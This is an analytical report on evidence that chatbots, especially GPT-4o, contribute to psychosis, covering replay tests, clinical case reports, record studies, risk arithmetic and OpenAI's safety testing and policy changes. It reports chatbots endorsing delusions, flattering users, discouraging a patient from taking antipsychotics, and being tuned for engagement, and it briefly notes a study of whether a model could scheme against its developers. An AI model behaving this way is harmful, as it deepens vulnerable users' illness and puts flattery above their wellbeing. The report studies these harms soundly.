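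A more basic limitation is that simulated users have no beliefs to strengthen. In both scripted tests, the next message was the same whatever the chatbot replied, so neither a gentle correction nor an endorsement could have changed the user's state. Kimi K2 could react to the replies, but it was playing a role assigned by the researchers. None of these users could lose sleep, stop seeing friends, or get bored and log off.

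Simulated users may not write as real people would. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that existing simulated users do not reproduce the pattern of successes and failures that real users have with the same AI agent. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which simulated users were often too compliant and too similar to one another, which can make an agent look more robust than it is. Both papers concern agents that carry out practical tasks. In tests involving delusions, a compliant simulated user might either give up a false belief too easily or cling to it because the researcher's instructions say so.

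### Replaying real conversations

The newest comparison of GPT-4o with later models, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 people who had reported harm. After each message from the person, the tested model was given the conversation so far and wrote the next reply, which another model, GPT-5.1, graded. The conversation then continued with the original reply instead of the tested model's.

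The table shows the share of replies with each kind of behaviour. "Delusional" covers replies in which the chatbot endorses a delusion, claims to be sentient, overstates its abilities or talks mystically about awakening.

| Replies | Delusional | Sycophantic | Romantic or friendly attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original chats | 86.2% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
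| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% | 11.1% |

GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model in the test, gave delusional replies less than a third as often as GPT-4o. GPT-4o gave them more often than the earlier GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 32.3 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and one version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had higher rates than GPT-4o, at 64.1 percent and about 70 percent respectively.

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies whose source was known, yet it did much better when tested again. The researchers expected this because they had picked the excerpts for their bad replies, and GPT-4o's replies vary partly by chance, so it would not repeat all of its worst ones. The repeat test also lacked ChatGPT's own instructions and memory, and may have used a different version of GPT-4o. Therefore, 86 percent is far too high as an estimate of GPT-4o's usual behaviour, while 50 percent may be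 too low for a vulnerable user in the app.

Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. Adding 100 more of the earlier messages before an excerpt raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after controlling for the number of delusional replies already in the history. In another comparison, where a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, 350 extra messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Short tests can therefore make a chatbot look safer than it would be after weeks of use.

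The comparison may still be slightly unfair to GPT-5.4, because it had to continue conversations that had already gone wrong with other models, and its own replies might never have led there. Eighteen people is also a small sample. OpenAI and Google helped fund the research.

Experts in Lantieri's case could replay her chats in the same way if OpenAI supplied the version of GPT-4o she used, its instructions and any stored memories. The results could show whether she got unusually bad replies and whether another model would have answered her differently, but not what she would have written or done after a different answer, because her later messages responded to the replies she received.

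## Does chatbot use cause psychosis?

Tests can show that GPT-4o endorsed delusions, but finding out whether such replies make people ill requires evidence about patients. The claim that chatbots cause psychosis may mean that a chatbot can make someone with no vulnerability psychotic, that it can trigger an episode in someone who was vulnerable but well, or only that it can worsen or shape an episode already under way. The illness may also come first and lead the person to use the chatbot, which epidemiologists call reverse causation.

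| Explanation | Before the heavy chatbot use | Without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New psychosis without vulnerability | No symptoms or risk factors | The person stays well |
| Trigger in a vulnerable person | Risk factors but no symptoms | The person stays well, or falls ill later |
| Worsening or colouring | Symptoms have started | The person falls ill anyway, perhaps less severely or with different delusions |
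| Reverse causation | Symptoms have started | The illness is much the same |

Nobody can observe the last column for a single patient. Doctors can investigate the middle one, but early symptoms are easy to miss. Psychosis often follows a prodrome, a period of vaguer changes such as anxiety, poor sleep and withdrawal from friends. An article on the blog Awesome Capital (2025) cites a Yale study that found an average of about 22 months between the early changes and a full episode. Someone with a typical prodrome would have started changing long before five weeks of intense chatting began. But the average doesn't fit everyone, and mania can develop within days.

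Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), illustrates reverse causation in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* with a patient who has bipolar disorder and takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. Heavy chatbot use could also be a sign, since a manic person who hardly sleeps and can't stop talking may well spend the night typing to a chatbot that always answers.

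*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man whom psychiatrists had already diagnosed with a first episode of psychosis. He had been on medication for six weeks with little improvement when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His earlier screen time had been a few hours of games and social media. The increase came after he fell ill, so it cannot explain his illness, though it could have hindered his recovery.

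The claim that chatbot use can cause psychosis in people with no vulnerability is the hardest to test, partly because doctors can always conclude afterwards that a patient was vulnerable. Known risk factors include a family history of psychosis, drug use, lack of sleep and recent trauma. Some psychiatrists also count caffeine use and an interest in mystical ideas, and by that standard most people have at least one risk factor.

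### What doctors have described

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), from UCSF, was the first detailed case report. It described a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she started using GPT-4o and asked it, among other things, whether her dead brother, a software engineer, had left behind an AI version of himself.

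GPT-4o's replies included a warning that it could never replace her brother, a list of his online traces, and a suggestion that she could build an AI that sounded like him. She spent another sleepless night chatting with it, and then a psychiatric hospital admitted her. She was agitated and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after a week.

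Three months later she had a second episode. By then her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she had lost sleep while travelling. ChatGPT had also moved her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Her delusions about her brother still returned, largely without the chatbot's encouragement. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that chatbots are more coincidental than causal. But they concluded from the logs of the first episode that GPT-4o had helped her delusions form, unlike a television or radio that merely features in a delusion.

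Both conclusions could be right. Lack of sleep and a stimulant may have made her prone to psychosis each time, while GPT-4o may have helped build a specific belief that could later return on its own. Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who is not involved in the case, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

A Danish case is stronger evidence for the chatbot's role. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who was finishing a master's thesis. Neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness, he took no drugs, and his blood tests were normal. About three months before his admission, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, and he later said, "It felt as though it knew me."

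Over the next four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could predict the stock market to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT's replies affirmed these ideas, linked them to the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him. He contacted politicians and spent two days walking the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. Seven months after he left hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time, although he had never taken the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

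The man is certain that none of it would have happened without ChatGPT, and Munkholm and Østergaard "fully agree". Their best evidence is the order of events. He began the intense chats about a month before his family noticed a change, and in the log, the delusions grow from message to message. His smartwatch recorded that he generally slept about eight hours a night, so lost sleep is a less likely explanation than in the UCSF case. However, his family recalled him sleeping less than usual when the change began.

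There are reasons to be more cautious than Munkholm and Østergaard are. The patient was under severe strain, with a relative dying and both parents newly diagnosed with serious illnesses. Uploading 200 pages of diary could itself have been an early sign of mania. He kept using ChatGPT in hospital, and it continued to confirm his delusions while doctors saw him improve, though he later said he was still psychotic when he left. The twenties are also a common age for a first episode of bipolar disorder, and seven months is too short to rule it out. Neither man was an independent observer, since Munkholm had treated the patient and Østergaard had proposed two years earlier that chatbots could cause such delusions.

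In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) thought drugs were the more likely cause of their patient's psychosis. The patient, a man in his thirties, had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He then slept about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o about his "spiritual awakening". It gave some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to quit his job without a plan, but mostly endorsed his grandiose ideas and played down the possibility that he was manic.

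This case is the most concrete evidence of how a chatbot could worsen an existing episode. GPT-4o discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that emergency doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused to take it. A chatbot that helps delay treatment can do harm even if it didn't contribute to the onset. Still, Shah and Morrin call the chatbot's contribution in this case speculative. He improved after the hospital banned ChatGPT from his care plan, but he also got olanzapine, sleep and time away from drugs.

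In the remaining reports, too, chatbot use is one of several possible causes. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. Her log began three months before she reached hospital. She also had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, a family history of mood disorder and a probable viral infection, and she regularly drank caffeinated energy drinks. About two months later she became depressed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder, which may already have been developing. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history, but several stresses had built up before her episode, and her mother had been treated for depression.

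Doctors publish such cases because they are striking. They don't write up people who use chatbots heavily and stay well, or those who become psychotic without using one. More case reports would therefore reveal little about how much chatbots add to the risk. A good report can still establish what the chatbot wrote and when symptoms appeared. Østergaard treats case reports as the first of three tracks of research, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*.

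### Searches of psychiatric records

Østergaard's group also searched the medical records of nearly 54,000 patients of the psychiatric services in one Danish region, covering September 2022 to June 2025, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. They searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested at their request, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers then read each note and judged whether the chatbot might have done harm.

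They concluded that it might have for 38 patients, including 11 with delusions and 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, such as to understand a diagnosis or feel less lonely. The 38 were 0.07 percent of all patients, but the true share could be much higher because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish student with the tariff delusions mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, and nobody followed it up at the time.

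A larger American study is more informative about when in an illness the chatbot appears. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only the 73 patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. They sorted these patients into three groups: 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use; 17 who had used AI in ordinary ways, such as finding recipes; and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

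Of the 28 whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61 percent) were in their first episode, compared with 18 percent of the ordinary users and 29 percent of those who only had delusions about AI. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. Another possibility is that the notes mention chatbots more often at a first episode, because doctors take a fuller history from new patients and alarmed relatives bring in the chat logs.

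The researchers also judged what part the chatbot had played:

| Judgement | Patients |
|---|---|
| Amplifier: it worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 |
| Object: the delusions were about the AI | 6 |
| Catalyst: it precipitated symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| None of the categories | 1 |

A first episode doesn't mean that the chatbot started the psychosis. Only 10 patients fell outside the amplifier group, so at least 7 of the 17 in a first episode were in it, with symptoms that the researchers thought were already there. Of all 28 patients, 16 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. The three catalyst cases come closest to new psychosis in a healthy person, but the researchers relied on notes that other people wrote for other purposes, and no one has clinically validated their categories.

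Twenty-four of the 28 cases entered the records after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This timing is consistent with the model being unusually harmful, but ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users over the same period, and doctors learned to ask about it. The notes named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

Neither study compared people who used chatbots with people who didn't. Health records show who became psychotic but rarely how much they had used chatbots beforehand. Sarma's group at UCSF is trying to collect some of that information by inviting psychiatric patients to share their chat logs, which the researchers will compare with what they know of each patient's mental health. Dated logs could show whether heavy use tends to come before or after the first symptoms. Researchers would still need to compare them with logs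 from people who stayed well.

### Where clinicians disagree

Pierre and Sarma both prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" to "AI psychosis". Pierre has seen a handful of such patients, according to UCSF (2026). Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, though he says no one knows for sure. He takes more seriously the possibility that a chatbot might worsen psychosis, for instance by bringing an episode on earlier. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or even worsen psychosis.

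Østergaard thinks doctors know enough to act. He argues that using chatbots is risky for people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he calls the cases in the Danish records "the tip of the iceberg". He also wants governments to regulate chatbots rather than let companies decide for themselves whether their products are safe enough. But he too says a causal link is difficult to prove.

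Other clinicians have reported cases of their own. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who saw seven people in a year, some with no previous mental illness, whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. Some of the seven may also be in the Vanderbilt records study. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of the roughly 30 people charged with violent felonies whom she had evaluated.

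The March 2026 review in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, raised the possibility that chatbots worsen psychotic symptoms, Rachel Sim reported for the news site Digit. It called for safety protocols designed with both patients and clinicians, but allowed that some people may benefit from using chatbots therapeutically. An earlier version of the review drew on 17 cases from the media, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. Morrin, who is also one of the two psychiatrists who reported the drug case, described the effect as "a sort of echo chamber for one". News reports can suggest a pattern, but journalists rarely have the medical records that would reveal an earlier illness.

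The two camps disagree less than their argument over the name suggests. Both think chatbots could plausibly worsen delusions, and neither claims proof. They disagree most about people with no known vulnerability, where Munkholm and Østergaard have one well-documented patient and Sarma has doubts but no contrary data. How much evidence a doctor needs depends on what she would use it for. A plausible risk is enough to justify advising someone with bipolar disorder not to chat through the night, because following that advice is a very small burden.

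The chatbot and the patient's vulnerability can also cause an episode together, so asking which was to blame can be a mistake. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy. If an episode needs both a sleepless, vulnerable person and a chatbot that agrees with her, removing either would have prevented it, and each is a cause of the whole episode. This mechanism is provisional, but it explains how a patient with several risk factors could still have been harmed by a chatbot.

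### OpenAI's 0.07 percent

OpenAI can look for warning signs in far more people than any hospital can. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania", and that these signs appear in about 0.01 percent of messages. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people.

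To make the estimate, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in real use. It called the result an initial analysis that could change significantly as its methods improved. Nobody examined the users, so 560,000 is an estimate of how many people sent messages that looked worrying rather than a count of diagnoses.

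OpenAI also warned about false alarms, which are a serious problem when counting something rare. Suppose one user in 10,000 is psychotic, and a detection system catches all of them but wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among a million users, it would flag 100 people who are ill and about 1,000 who are not. The error rate of OpenAI's system isn't public. If it wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The system must also miss people, since someone with severe delusions may ask ChatGPT only for help with a spreadsheet.

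Even a perfect count would include many people whose illness had nothing to do with ChatGPT. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If people with schizophrenia used ChatGPT as often as everyone else, its 800 million users would include more than 2.5 million of them, nearly five times the number OpenAI flagged. Most would show no signs of an emergency in any given week, but it would not be surprising if some did.

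To learn from OpenAI's estimate whether ChatGPT adds to the problem, researchers would need to know how many of the same people would have been psychotic or manic that week without it. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs is the share of psychiatric patients with a documented case over more than three years, while OpenAI's is the share of all users with possible signs in one week. Because the two percentages measure different things, their being small and fairly close isn't evidence that either is accurate.

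### How many episodes would happen by chance?

With so many users, some will have a first psychotic episode while using ChatGPT even if it has no effect at all. The number depends on how common first episodes are, which varies with age and place. At a rate of 27 per 100,000 people a year, taken here as an assumption, the expected number in any five weeks is

800,000,000 × (27 / 100,000) × (5 / 52) ≈ 20,800.

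At a rate of 15 per 100,000, the answer would be about 11,500, and at 50 per 100,000 it would be about 38,500. ChatGPT users may also differ from the general population. If many of them are young adults, the number would be higher, because psychosis often begins at that age.

So a few hundred stories of people who became psychotic while using ChatGPT are roughly what one would expect whether or not it is harmless. The number of news reports or lawsuits is therefore not a good reason to conclude that ChatGPT causes psychosis or that it is harmless. If it raised every user's risk by a tenth, it would cause about 2,000 extra first episodes every five weeks, which would be very hard to distinguish from the 20,800 expected anyway.

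Psychosis would coincide with intense chatbot use less often than with chatbot use in general. If one user in 100 chatted for hours a day, about 200 of those eight million people would have a first episode in any five weeks by chance. That share is hypothetical, but it shows that coincidence can explain many cases even among heavy users. Coincidence is a weaker explanation when a delusion develops reply by reply in the chat log, as in the Danish case, though reverse causation could still account for some of that.

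At a rate of 27 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the chance that a particular person has one in a particular five weeks is about 1 in 38,500. That figure wouldn't help a plaintiff's lawyer show that the timing of Lantieri's episode was more than a coincidence, because she wasn't picked at random and then followed. The public knows about her because she had an episode. It would be more useful to know how much more often people like her become psychotic when they use a chatbot than when they don't.

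The 560,000 figure is a count of possible signs in one week, including signs of long-standing illness, while the 20,800 figure is the number of new episodes expected over five weeks if ChatGPT has no effect. Subtracting one from the other would therefore be meaningless, and neither figure shows whether chatbot use causes psychosis.

### Relative risk and the single patient

Epidemiologists would answer whether chatbot use causes psychosis with a relative risk (RR), which is the risk of psychosis among people exposed to something divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. An RR of 1 means the risk is the same in both groups. If 30 in 100,000 non-users and 60 in 100,000 users have a first episode in a year, the RR is 2.

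If the two groups are otherwise alike, about 30 of the 60 users would have fallen ill anyway, and the other 30 are excess cases. The excess as a share of all cases among users is the attributable fraction:

(RR − 1) / RR.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

If the relative risk (RR) is above 2, more than half of the cases among chatbot users would not have happened without chatbot use. So if nothing else is known about a patient who used a chatbot, it was more likely than not a necessary cause of their psychosis. Civil courts use the same "more likely than not" standard of proof, so the RR for a group can be relevant to an individual's case.

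General causation is whether chatbot use can cause psychosis at all, and specific causation is whether it caused one person's episode. A relative risk (RR) reliably above 1 would support general causation, but at an RR of 1.5, a randomly chosen patient's episode would still probably have happened without the chatbot.

The studies described so far give no relative risk for psychosis among chatbot users. The Vanderbilt percentages don't provide one either, because everyone in the comparison already had a psychotic disorder. First episodes were more than three times as common among patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use as among the ordinary users, but that ratio is about the stage of the illness and not the risk of getting it.

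If researchers do produce an estimate, an average over all users could mislead. Suppose heavy, sleepless use multiplies the risk by 5 for one user in 100 and everyone else's risk is unchanged. If all users started with the same risk, the average relative risk would be 1.04 and the attributable fraction about 4 percent, but the attributable fraction among the heavy users would be 80 percent. Lantieri's experts would want a figure for people who used a chatbot as she did, and the companies would want it to account for any other risk factors she had.

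An RR below 2 would not rule out harm to a particular person either. If there were 10 episodes among 100,000 non-users and 15 among 100,000 users, then by the formula, chatbots would account for a third of the users' episodes. But if chatbots also prevented 4 of the 10 episodes users would otherwise have had, perhaps by persuading people to see a doctor early, then only 6 of the 15 would have happened anyway, and chatbots caused the other 9, or 60 percent. A chatbot could also do real damage by bringing an episode forward a year, without changing how many people eventually became ill.

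The size of the study would be a lesser problem. At a rate of 27 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, researchers who followed 100,000 heavy users and 100,000 non-users for a year should see about 27 in each group if chatbots have no effect. If chatbots double the risk, they should see about 54 among the heavy users, enough to tell the two results apart. Over only five weeks, a doubled risk would mean about five episodes among heavy users and two or three among non-users, a difference that could easily be chance.

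Reverse causation is harder to deal with. The usual remedy is to ignore exposure shortly before the diagnosis, when the illness may already have been changing people's behaviour. If the prodrome lasts 22 months on average, researchers would have to ignore nearly two years of chatbot use, including the intense final weeks that the case reports and Lantieri's lawyers describe. If they ignored less, they would count heavy use that was an early symptom as exposure, which would make chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

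A trial could test more directly whether chatbot use makes existing psychotic illness worse. Doctors could offer help with cutting down chatbot use to some patients with a psychotic disorder, chosen at random, then compare their relapses and hospital admissions with those of the other patients. Fewer relapses in the group offered help would be good evidence that chatbot use worsens existing illness, but much weaker evidence about its effect on people who had never been ill.

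## How did OpenAI test GPT-4o, and what did it change later?

Lantieri's lawyers accuse OpenAI of cutting GPT-4o's safety testing to one week and loosening its guardrails. The public evidence on both claims is much better than the evidence about her own conversations. OpenAI did squeeze one set of tests into a week, but those tests had little to do with delusions.

### The one-week charge

The charge goes back to a July 2024 Washington Post report, which the Sun Journal also carried. Three people familiar with the matter said some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressured to rush through a new testing protocol so the company could launch GPT-4o in May. Testers fit the evaluations into one week, despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. One of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

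A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests confirmed that they took a week. He said this was enough time to complete them but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed beforehand, and in April the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the results were alarming. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners.

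The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI defined catastrophic risks as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Even longer tests of this kind would not have flagged a chatbot for reinforcing one woman's paranoia.

Lawyers later expanded the charge with two claims the Post had not reported. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT, are suing OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* (Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, 2025) alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned evaluation into the week and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from the state's own suit against OpenAI, repeats both claims in similar words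 and takes its quotations from the press. The number of lawsuits making the charge is therefore a poor guide to the amount of evidence for it. Internal emails or sworn testimony would be better evidence of what Altman decided.

### What the tests covered

OpenAI described its testing in the *GPT-4o System Card*, which it published on August 8, 2024, nearly three months after the model's release. The catastrophic-risk tests covered four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low-risk in all of them except persuasion, which it rated borderline medium.

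The persuasion tests measured how far articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o changed people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was more persuasive than the human writers in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall. Although persuasion sounds close to what Lantieri's lawyers describe, these tests didn't measure what happens when a chatbot agrees for weeks with something the user already fears. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped "mass manipulation" from the framework it uses to assess risks before a release, according to Georgetown Law.

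Other testing took much longer than a week. More than 100 outside "red teamers", people who try to make a model misbehave, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. The subjects they tested included self-harm and the risk of people treating the model as human. But the public had been using GPT-4o since May 13, and the red teamers focused on its new voice features, most of which OpenAI had not yet released. Two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, tested the model only after its text version was public. METR studied its ability to carry out long tasks alone, and Apollo studied whether it could scheme against its developers.

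OpenAI noticed that some early testers used language suggesting an emotional bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." The company said these cases appeared harmless but warned that users might come to need less human contact, and that a model that remembers personal details could encourage dependence. It said it intended to study emotional reliance further. By August 2024, OpenAI had identified in writing the kind of dependence that Lantieri's lawyers allege, but it had not reported measuring that dependence or testing for delusions.

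The Raines' lawyers also dispute how OpenAI tested for self-harm, citing results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100 percent on instructions for self-harm when testers sent one message at a time, but 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. In the *First Amended Complaint*, the lawyers infer that OpenAI had judged GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single messages. That inference is too strong, because most of the red teamers held longer conversations, but it may be right about the scored tests. The newer test may also have used harder questions, in which case the length of the conversations would explain only part of the drop.

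On August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". It said it had learned this "over time", which leaves open whether it knew before releasing GPT-4o.

### The safety staff who left

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for controlling far more advanced AI systems, resigned within days of GPT-4o's release. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that "we have a lot more to do", according to Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). In April 2025, when asked about the departures, he pointed to the company's track record.

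The Florida Attorney General alleges that the rushed review of GPT-4o drove both men out, but the remarks quoted in the lawsuits suggest they left over the company's priorities. Leike told the board that OpenAI was putting products and revenue first and safety third, and complained publicly that his team struggled to get computing power. Florida alleges that OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but gave it 1 to 2 percent. These complaints are serious, but they concern research on future systems, not the tests of GPT-4o.

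The account of William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, is weaker evidence about GPT-4o than the lawsuits suggest. He described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet launch dates. The Raines' lawyers place his remark after GPT-4o's release, but he had left OpenAI in February 2024, three months before the release.

A more relevant warning came from Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. In 2020 the company was supplying its technology to Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Krueger tested OpenAI's model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more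 than 40 current and former employees, quotes her as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Some of her colleagues argued at the time that adults should be free to use such apps. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways.

### The written rules on self-harm

The allegation that OpenAI removed safeguards is based largely on the company's published rules for how ChatGPT should behave, which it has called the Model Spec since May 2024.

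| Version | What it told the model to do |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| May 2024 | Give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, without changing or quitting the conversation |
| February 2025 | Never encourage or enable self-harm, take extra care in risky situations, show empathy, suggest support, and never change or quit the conversation |
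| October 2025 | Also avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, respond safely to possible delusions or mania, and respect users' real-world relationships |

The Raines' lawyers read the 2022 version as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they reproduce in the *First Amended Complaint* covers only requests for "inappropriate content". Someone who writes that she feels like dying has not obviously requested any. The lawyers also say elsewhere that the new rules still required ChatGPT to refuse requests for help with self-harm, which complicates the claim that OpenAI abolished refusals in May 2024. The advice for talking to someone in distress clearly did change. Many clinicians would prefer a sympathetic reply with a crisis number to "I can't answer that."

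The lawyers' criticism of the instruction never to quit the conversation is stronger. A counsellor who stays on the line can call for help, but GPT-4o could only keep replying, and OpenAI later admitted that its safeguards might weaken as the conversation went on. The lawyers add that the May 2024 rules required the model to assume good intentions and not to ask users what they meant, which would make it harder to recognise a person at risk.

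In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off a list of disallowed content that included sexual content involving minors. TIME noted that the company kept a separate instruction not to encourage or enable self-harm. The change moved and softened the rule without deleting it. According to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*, OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said it continuously refines its systems to protect users.

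The Raines also point out that their son's use rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025. That fits their theory, but a teenager in growing distress might have spent more time with the chatbot under the old rules too. A published rule only describes how OpenAI wants a model to behave. The model's behaviour depends on its training and the instructions it receives, so GPT-4o may not have changed on the date given in the document.

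These arguments help Lantieri less than the Raines, because her lawyers describe GPT-4o confirming her paranoia, and the disputed rules are mostly about self-harm. In its February 2025 advice on mental health, OpenAI did tell the model to avoid judgment and dismissiveness. A model could follow that advice and still question a delusion kindly, but training it to avoid seeming dismissive might also make it slower to disagree. OpenAI added its explicit instruction about baseless beliefs in October 2025 and said it was spelling out a longstanding goal.

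### What OpenAI knew about distressed users

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

OpenAI could not easily tell how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

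The Raines, by contrast, allege that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental health crises and psychotic episodes after May 2024, but they plead this only on information and belief. They have firmer evidence that OpenAI's software could detect signs of self-harm. The software flagged 377 messages in their son's chats, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. Both accounts can be true, since software may score a message without anyone at the company looking at the score. The flags concern self-harm, so they don't show that OpenAI could have detected a user's growing paranoia.

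OpenAI did have some general evidence about heavy use. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but the company still had reason to look more closely at its heaviest users.

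After the sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI restored a version from late March. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the March version was one of them. Hundreds of millions of people therefore went back to a model he had found too flattering. OpenAI's launch checks still did not include a test for sycophancy, though its rival Anthropic had developed one by 2022.

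### Engagement as a goal

Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking. Tech Justice Law makes this claim on behalf of Michael Lines, and the Raines' lawyers say GPT-4o's memory, flattery and human-like phrases were among the features that served this purpose.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, under Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success. Four employees said that people who tried the sycophantic update before its release were more likely to return daily. A spokesperson said that OpenAI aims for "healthy engagement" and watches return rates because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

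The reporting supports the claim that OpenAI chose a version people return to, but not that it trained the model to make them dependent. The effect on a vulnerable user could still be similar. If flattery brings people back, a company that picks the version with the highest return rate will tend to pick a flattering one, even if nobody there wants flattery.

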